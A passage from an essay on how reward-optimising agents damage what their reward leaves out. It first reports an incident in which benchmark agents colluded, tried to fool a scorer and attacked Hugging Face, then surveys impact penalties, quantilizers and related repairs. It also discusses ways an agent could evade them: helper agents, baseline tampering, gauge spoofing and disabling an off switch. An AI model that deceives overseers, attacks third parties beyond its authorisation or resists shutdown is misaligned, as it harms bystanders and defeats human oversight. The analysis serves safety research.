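The largest incident also began with a test, when OpenAI was running a benchmark called ExploitGym in July. In ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. For an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs, the agent can't get the flag through the intended flaw. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave METR's investigators access to about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

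OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They soon worked out how to produce the correct flags without breaking in. However, the benchmark's published description led them to believe that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained a flag in the wrong way, so they looked for a way to fool it. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR judged that they did so mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and stealing solutions seems to have been a lesser motive. Many of the agents were already sure that their task had no legitimate solution.

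The agents were trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. OpenAI's scorer tested only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

The attack therefore followed from what the agents believed about the score. They thought the score depended on the flag and the record of their actions, and they put great effort into both. They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, but they didn't expect it to count against them if they could hide it from the scorer. They showed no interest in disguising their written reasoning, which they seemed to think the scorer wouldn't read. METR isn't sure why they thought so, but suggests they may have learned it in training, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on such reasoning.

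These agents thought about their score constantly, which is some evidence against relying on Turner's point that trained agents need not pursue reward. But they weren't all simply maximising their own scores. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but give the others useful information. METR found a general inclination to help other agents, and an OpenAI researcher said that the models had sometimes been trained to work together.

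METR's conclusions are preliminary. Its investigators had six days on site and far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it gave a misleading picture. The other model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

### Authorisation is not the scope of a reward

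An agent can exceed its authorisation in ways its reward covers. The plant's agent would do so if it broke its permit and lost reward for it. These incidents therefore don't necessarily show agents damaging what their reward left out.

The models in these incidents may have been trained on a reward that counted only success. Or they may have been trained on one that punished rule-breaking, but learned to follow the rules only in situations like those in training. Either could produce the same behaviour, and AI companies publish too little about their training rewards for outsiders to tell which happened. The terms of METR's investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

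The test scores are easier to judge than the training rewards. OpenAI's ExploitGym scorer checked only the flag, so its score did not account for Hugging Face, whatever the training reward contained. The agents in AISI's incident also had to retrieve a flag, and the maintainer's trust was not part of that task.

The 112 runs in which AISI found nothing wrong show that a capable agent with internet access doesn't always act against bystanders, but not that the agents cared about them. Under the break-even rule, an agent leaves alone whatever it has no use for, and one that can solve its challenge inside the simulated network has no use for a stranger's software project. AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But this can't be the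 whole explanation, because agents sometimes went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

### Consumption, rearrangement and accident

None of these cases resembles draining a lake. The closest the incidents come is the agents' use of other people's computers. Before the attack on Hugging Face, they gained control of computing capacity that a customer had rented from a cloud company and used it as a base. The volunteer who had to deal with the malicious code also lost a little time, which is a scarce resource. In the harvesting simulation, Claude 3.5 Haiku did run down a shared stock, but this also reduced its own later harvests, so a stronger optimiser would have kept the stock high.

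Most of the agents' deliberate actions look more like the dam. They tried to change a project's code, its maintainers' beliefs and the records of the agents' own work, because each change would have made success more likely. In AISI's simulation, Astra also posted comments from fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Agents copied private data from Hugging Face, which left the original data in place but no longer private.

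The clearest accidents are the destruction of the green cells, which were of no use to the agents, and the deletion of the mail server in *Agents of Chaos*. Newer models may cause fewer such accidents. OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. Its examples of these actions include unauthorised transactions and getting round controls as well as data loss, so this doesn't show that accidents in particular have become rarer.

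The Hugging Face episode also included an accident. On 4 July, a few days before the attack, agents used an internal OpenAI software store so heavily that they caused an outage. They gained nothing from the outage, and it set off a security investigation. OpenAI paused some evaluations and replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the messages agents had been leaving for one another.

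## Ways to protect what the reward does not mention

An agent that damages something its reward ignores has no reason to stop, so researchers have tried to give it one or to limit what it does. They can penalise the agent for changing the world, try to work out what the reward left out, or have the agent optimise less hard. Each approach has some support from proofs or small test worlds. Whether they would protect the lake from a strong agent depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook, and some of those assumptions fail when the agent is part of the world.

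### Charging for change

An impact penalty charges the agent for changing the world, so the designer doesn't have to list the trout, the view and everything else that matters. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

task reward − β × d(present state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state the designer compares the world with, d measures how far the world has moved from it, and β sets how heavily to penalise that distance.

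Penalising irreversible changes is more flexible than banning them. A ban would stop an agent from making an omelette, because that requires breaking eggs. With a penalty, the agent can still make one if the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty for breaking the eggs. The penalty for breaking a vase can still be large enough that the agent walks around it, even though knocking it over would save a few seconds.

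One simple choice for d is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But d then reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which measures how many states the agent has put out of reach:

d = average over all states x of max(reach(baseline, x) − reach(present, x), 0)

In the simplest version, reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent could eventually get from s to x and 0 if it couldn't. In another version, reach(s, x) is lower the longer it takes to get from s to x.

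Suppose the lake can be full, half full or empty, and nothing refills it. From a full lake, all three states are reachable. Draining half the lake makes the full state unreachable, so d is ⅓. Draining all of it makes the half-full state unreachable too, so d is ⅔. Under the simple measure, d would be 1 in both cases, so an agent that had drained half the lake would get no extra penalty for draining the rest.

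The penalty weight β still matters. If half the lake is worth 20 tonnes to the agent and all of it is worth 40, the agent leaves the lake alone when β is above 60 and drains it when β is below 60. To choose β well, the designer needs to know roughly what the lake is worth in tonnes, which is the kind of information the reward was missing. A designer could start with a high β and lower it until the agent does something useful, but the first useful thing the agent does might be to drain the lake.

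### What to compare the world with

The obvious baseline for measuring side effects is the world as it was when the agent started, but this penalises the agent for changes it didn't cause and so gives it a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Agents that used relative reachability with this baseline took the sushi off the belt. Such an agent might also stop people from fishing in a lake.

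Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose a vase is about to fall off the belt and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. In the baseline the vase breaks, so as long as the vase stays intact, it counts as a change. In the experiments, several versions of the penalty led the agent to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

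The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems. It compares the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action. This penalises the agent for each change only once, when it makes the change, and the agent gains nothing by undoing it later.

This baseline can miss delayed effects. Opening a valve barely changes the lake in the first second, but the lake will then drain even if the agent does nothing more. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate the future with and without the action, with the agent doing nothing afterwards in either case, and compare the results. In their tests, relative reachability with this baseline avoided interference and offsetting, and kept the agent from pushing the box into the corner.

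They also describe a problem that this doesn't solve. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Spilling coffee on the seats is trivial compared with a crash, so the driver isn't penalised for it. A plant whose furnaces would explode without constant attention has the same problem, since the explosion in the baseline could hide extensive damage to the lake.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

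Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced a related penalty called attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that it won't actually pursue. The agent pays whenever an action changes how well it could achieve them:

penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) ÷ scale(s)

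Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal. The scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ values for doing nothing, which makes λ easier to set.

The auxiliary goals can be random. A broken vase hinders every goal that requires an intact vase, and being stuck in a corner hinders almost every goal. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals may also preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers should have given it. Turner and colleagues found that five random goals were enough for good behaviour in their small test worlds, which suggests that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are related.

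They tested the method in five worlds, in which the agent should avoid:

- pushing a box into a corner
- bumping into a person
- disabling its own off switch
- rescuing a vase and then putting it back on the belt
- blocking a pallet on its way to a person

The next table shows which versions got the best possible result.

| Version | Box | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
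| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Full method, stepwise baseline | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Starting state as baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Never acting as baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Charge only for lost abilities | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

The last row shows why the formula uses an absolute value. An agent that avoids shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a penalty for losses alone gives it no reason to leave the off switch working. But penalising gains can get in the way of changes people want, as Krakovna and colleagues note.

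The results are better evidence about the design of the penalty than about its reliability at scale. The successful agent could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of a tiny world. A version that learned without such a model disabled its off switch, because it compared the effects of its actions over only one step. The penalty can also stop an agent from doing its job. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal, because finishing would have ended its ability to pursue anything else.

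A lake is much harder to represent than a grid. Suppose it has 1,000 possible water levels and 1,000 possible temperatures. That makes a million states, and exact relative reachability compares every pair of them, a trillion in all. Attainable utility preservation needs only the auxiliary goals, and Turner and colleagues speculate that a small sample of goals relevant to the task would be enough. A goal that depends on trout would make the agent sensitive to anything that affects them. But somebody has to think of trout, or at least include them in the description of the world used to generate random goals. If the agent's model has no fish in it, killing the fish doesn't change any of its Q values.

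*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts this kind of penalty to language-model agents, replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers.

### Helpers that escape the penalty

The penalty applies to one agent, but that agent may be able to build others. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has shown how an agent can use such a helper to get round penalties of this kind.

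Suppose the plant's agent uses the stepwise baseline. It builds a second controller from spare parts and programs it to wait two steps before acting. During construction, the agent could still drop the project and pursue any auxiliary goal as well as before, because the second controller hasn't acted yet. The auxiliary values therefore stay the same, and the agent incurs no penalty. Afterwards the agent does nothing, which this baseline never penalises. The second controller has no penalty in its own objective and can drain the lake.

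Simulating further into the future doesn't necessarily prevent this. The agent could program the helper to preserve the agent's abilities while the agent behaves as the simulation assumes, and to act freely once the agent does anything else. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the helper has less freedom, because the agent is penalised for any lasting change in what it could achieve. Even then, the helper may be able to gain power that the agent would have been penalised for gaining itself.

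These examples come from grids where parts are nearby and building something disturbs nothing else. In a real plant, taking parts and electricity would probably affect some auxiliary goal, and with enough of these goals the penalty might be high. But a stronger agent is also better at finding a way to build the helper without changing much.

The trick works because the formula treats one machine as "the agent", but the physical world has no sharp line between an agent and the machines it builds. *Embedded Agency* describes a related problem within a single mind. Its agent, Emmy, has to either reason without creating intelligent subsystems or keep any she creates weak, contained or fully aligned with her goals.

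An agent could also tamper with the baseline. A program on the plant's computer calculates what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and an agent that can rewrite that program can make a drained lake look normal. This is a form of reward tampering, and the remedies for it apply here too.

Even "doing nothing" is ambiguous for an agent that runs on a physical computer. If it means sending no commands but still planning, the heat from the agent's processors warms the lake in the baseline too, so the agent is never penalised for it. Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as having the same effect as being switched off for that step. The penalty then includes the heat, but the agent has to predict what the plant would do if the agent were off.

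### Treating the reward as evidence

An impact penalty protects things without identifying which of them people value, while other methods try to find out. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the agent treats its reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It considers other reward functions that would have fitted the situations the designer had in mind, and allows that one of them may be right.

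Suppose the lake's level never changed while the engineers were testing the plant. A reward of

tonnes

and a reward of

tonnes − 1,000 × (metres by which the lake falls)

would then have given identical scores in every test. Now the agent has a chance to gain 40 tonnes by lowering the lake five metres. By the first reward this is a gain of 40, and by the second it's a loss of 4,960. An agent that gives both rewards equal weight expects a loss of 2,460 and leaves the water alone.

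But the method assumes that the reward was right for the situations it came from. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it gives no protection if the reward was already wrong in training. If trout died throughout the tests without affecting the reward, the agent would conclude that dead trout are acceptable. The agent also has to consider a reward that includes the lake, which it can do only if its model represents the lake.

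### Reading preferences from the state of the world

In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed that an agent could also infer what people want from the state of the world when the agent arrives. People have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. If a vase stands unbroken in a room that people cross every day, they have probably been walking round it, which suggests that they want it intact.

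An intact vase can be strong evidence that people care about it. Suppose people who don't care about the vase have a 10% chance of breaking it each time they cross the room, while people who do care never break it. The vase then has only about a 0.5% chance of surviving 50 crossings by people who don't care. If the agent began by thinking that both possibilities were equally likely and finds the vase intact after 50 crossings, it should be more than 99% sure that they care.

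The inference depends on what people would otherwise have done. A vase in a locked cupboard would be intact whether or not anyone cared about it. The lake may be similar, because rain fills it and the trout breed without help. A path that goes round the nesting ground or an old limit on catches would be better evidence of what people care about than the presence of fish, which proves little. The method probably works best for things people have had to take care of.

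Things nobody chose can mislead an agent that infers people's preferences from the state of the world. If an earlier factory warmed the lake to 21 degrees, the agent may conclude that people like it warm. Krakovna and colleagues expect the method to make the agent interfere in a changing world, because it uses the starting state as a baseline. Turner and colleagues note that the method assumes the correct reward is a weighted sum of features, an assumption their own penalty doesn't need.

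Embedding matters here because the agent's evidence about what people want comes from people and their surroundings, which the agent can change. An agent that learns from the state of the world before it acts can't have tampered with that state, but if it keeps learning while it acts, its own effects get into the data. If a lake has been warm for years under the agent's control, the agent might conclude that people chose to keep it warm.

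### Holding attributes fixed or updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose repairs within the model they used to prove that optimising a proxy that includes only some attributes drives the others to their minimum. They keep the compactness condition and add two assumptions, roughly that attributes have diminishing returns and that each additional unit of an attribute takes at least as many resources as the last.

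One way to protect the unmentioned attributes is to hold them at their present values. The designer defines the proxy as true utility with those values filled in. As long as the agent keeps the attributes fixed, the proxy equals true utility, so raising the proxy also raises true utility.

In the recommender example, suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 2, and diversity and well-being at 5. If the agent holds the last two at 5, it can raise the first two only to 5, and true utility reaches its maximum of 20. It reaches the maximum because diversity and well-being happened to start at their best values. If they had started at 1 and stayed there, revenue and engagement quality would have risen to 7, and true utility would have risen from 6 to 16, a large improvement but still below the maximum.

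Another repair is to let people replace the proxy or switch the agent off at regular intervals. This is not enough by itself, because in the worst case the agent might destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone can react, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it lowers an unmentioned attribute only when this frees resources it uses to raise the proxy.

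With an efficient agent, people should build the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, those for which a little extra resource adds the most true utility. Small increases in this proxy are then guaranteed to raise true utility. In the recommender example, the original proxy of revenue and engagement quality was the right choice until all four attributes reached 5 and their sensitivities were equal. People should have switched the agent off at that point. The agent also has to change the world slowly enough for people to react.

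Combining the two repairs gives a stronger result. At each step, the proxy contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds everything else fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best state for people. The example calculation below starts from a state the original proxy damaged.

| Step | Attributes in the proxy | Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | True utility |
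|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none yet | 7, 7, 1, 1 | 16 |
| 1 | revenue and diversity | 5, 7, 5, 1 | 18 |
| 2 | engagement and well-being | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |

Two incomplete proxies, used one after the other, undo the damage that a single one caused.

### Whether people could make these measurements

Neth objects that these repairs require the measurements that people lacked when they turned to a proxy. An agent can't hold well-being fixed unless something detects when it changes. Choosing the next proxy requires knowing the sensitivity of every attribute, which depends on true utility. If people could measure all this, Neth writes, it isn't clear why they would use proxies at all. His objections to the compactness condition apply here too.

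Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make an agent avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Neth's objection is decisive against using their proof as a guarantee in practice, but it has less force against rougher versions of the repairs. In the table, people only need to know which attributes most and least deserve extra resources, not how much each is worth. The residents may be quite sure that the lake matters more than another tonne without being able to put a number on either. A fence or a fixed limit on pumping can also hold something steady without anyone measuring its value.

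Neth accepts the broader lesson that changing the proxy over time can sometimes prevent harm. He also considers requiring the agent to do well on several proxies at once. That helps if the proxies have different faults, but it doesn't protect anything they all leave out.

Updating the proxy also depends on the people who do it, who are part of the world the agent acts on. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note, the agent must not hinder their ability to adjust the proxy. An agent that pursues the current proxy may have a reason to hinder them, like the agent on the grid that avoided its user to escape a correction. It could also change people's judgement. If the residents decide what to add to the reward by saying what they miss, and the agent gets them used to a lake without trout, they will never add trout.

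### Stopping early

Neth then considers a strategy that requires less measurement. People build the best proxy they can, let the agent optimise it, and stop it when things start getting worse. They only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling. Karwowski and colleagues suggested a similar form of early stopping for reinforcement learning.

In the recommender example, suppose people notice a decline in true utility only after it reaches one full unit. They would stop the agent when the proxy reaches about 12.6, leaving true utility at 19 instead of the 14.1 it falls to if nobody intervenes. Even a short delay can lose much of this benefit, because true utility is down to 16 by the time the proxy reaches 14.

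Delays are likely when nobody measures what is being damaged. A fall in the number of young trout this year may not reduce catches for several years. People also have to work out the cause. A drought can lower the lake when the plant is doing no harm, and a wet year can hide the effect of its pumps. Neth adds that true utility may fall from the start, in which case stopping early limits the loss but doesn't produce a gain.

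Early stopping also requires a way to stop the agent. For an embedded agent, the off switch is part of the world it can act on, and so are the reports people use to decide when to press it. Neth mentions some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks that getting an AI to accept shutdown is probably more tractable than building the best proxy for every state of the world. This seems right, because an off switch can work without a description of everything people value. But people have to use it before the agent causes irreversible damage, such as a fish population dying out.

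### Picking at random from the better plans

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation before anything goes wrong. It starts from a base policy, such as the range of plans that human operators would normally choose. The agent ranks these plans by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often the base policy would choose it.

Suppose the base policy chooses a certain plan with probability p. The quantilizer chooses it with probability at most p/q, because it has only narrowed the choice to a fraction q of the original probability. If harm is never negative, it follows that

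expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the base policy

In this example, a ruined lake counts as a harm of 1 and anything else as 0. If human operators would ruin the lake once in every 1,000 plans, the base policy's expected harm is 0.001. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.1, and it reaches 0.1 only if every ruinous plan scores in the top 1%. A maximiser's expected harm could be 1.

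The designer doesn't need to know which plans are ruinous, or even that the lake matters, because the bound covers any harm that the base policy rarely causes. It also covers a plan that a satisficer might choose, which is to build a maximiser to do the task. If human operators would almost never do that, the quantilizer is unlikely to do it either.

However, a 10% chance of ruining the lake is high, and it applies to each decision. Over ten independent decisions, the chance of ruining the lake at least once is 65%. A larger q is safer but gives up more of the benefit of optimisation. The method also allows any harm that is common under the base policy. If operators routinely warm the lake, a quantilizer that imitates them can warm it too.

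In an embedded setting, the base policy can change. Suppose the plant updates the base policy each year from records of its operators' plans. After the quantilizer has run for a year, the records contain its plans, so the next version picks the top 1% of the top 1%. The factor of 100 becomes 10,000, which raises the bound from 0.1 to 10. Since the harm can't exceed 1, the bound no longer gives any protection. The designers would need to keep the original human records where the agent can't change them, and those records would become less useful as conditions at the plant changed.

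### Charging for unfamiliar behaviour

An agent can optimise the proxy with a penalty for departing from a base policy. This is a form of regularisation, which means adding a penalty to discourage extreme solutions. In 2025 Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed a version for correlated proxies, which track the true reward under ordinary behaviour but may stop doing so under optimisation.

A short calculation shows why staying close to the base policy helps. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true utility under the base policy, and measure gains in standard deviations. Let D be the average, under the base policy, of

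(new probability of an outcome ÷ old probability − 1)²

D is zero if the agent behaves exactly like the base policy, and it grows quickly if the agent makes rare outcomes common. For any positive correlation, a standard inequality then gives

gain in true utility ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × D)) ÷ r

The square root is the most that the unrelated part of the proxy can add to the proxy's gain. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy follows a normal distribution under the base policy. The table shows what the inequality guarantees when the agent picks at random from the top half, tenth or hundredth of outcomes, as a quantilizer would.

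| Share of outcomes kept | D | Gain in proxy | Guaranteed change in true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.80 | at least +0.25 |
| 10% | 9 | 1.75 | at least −0.06 |
| 1% | 99 | 2.67 | at least −4.1 |

Mild selection is certain to help in this example, even in the worst case. Stronger selection might help more or do serious harm, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone. If the proxy and true utility were jointly normal, keeping the top 1% would raise true utility by about 2.1 standard deviations.

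Neth's objection about measurement also applies here, since someone has to estimate r. But people would have to judge true utility only for outcomes of ordinary behaviour, which they can observe without much risk, and wouldn't need to predict how they would feel about an empty lake.

It matters whether the penalty applies to the agent's actions or to their results. Opening one valve slightly further than usual is an ordinary action, but it could empty the lake over a summer. A penalty on results would count the empty lake as unusual, provided the plant's instruments recorded it. An agent that controlled the water gauge could avoid that penalty by keeping the reading normal while the lake drained.
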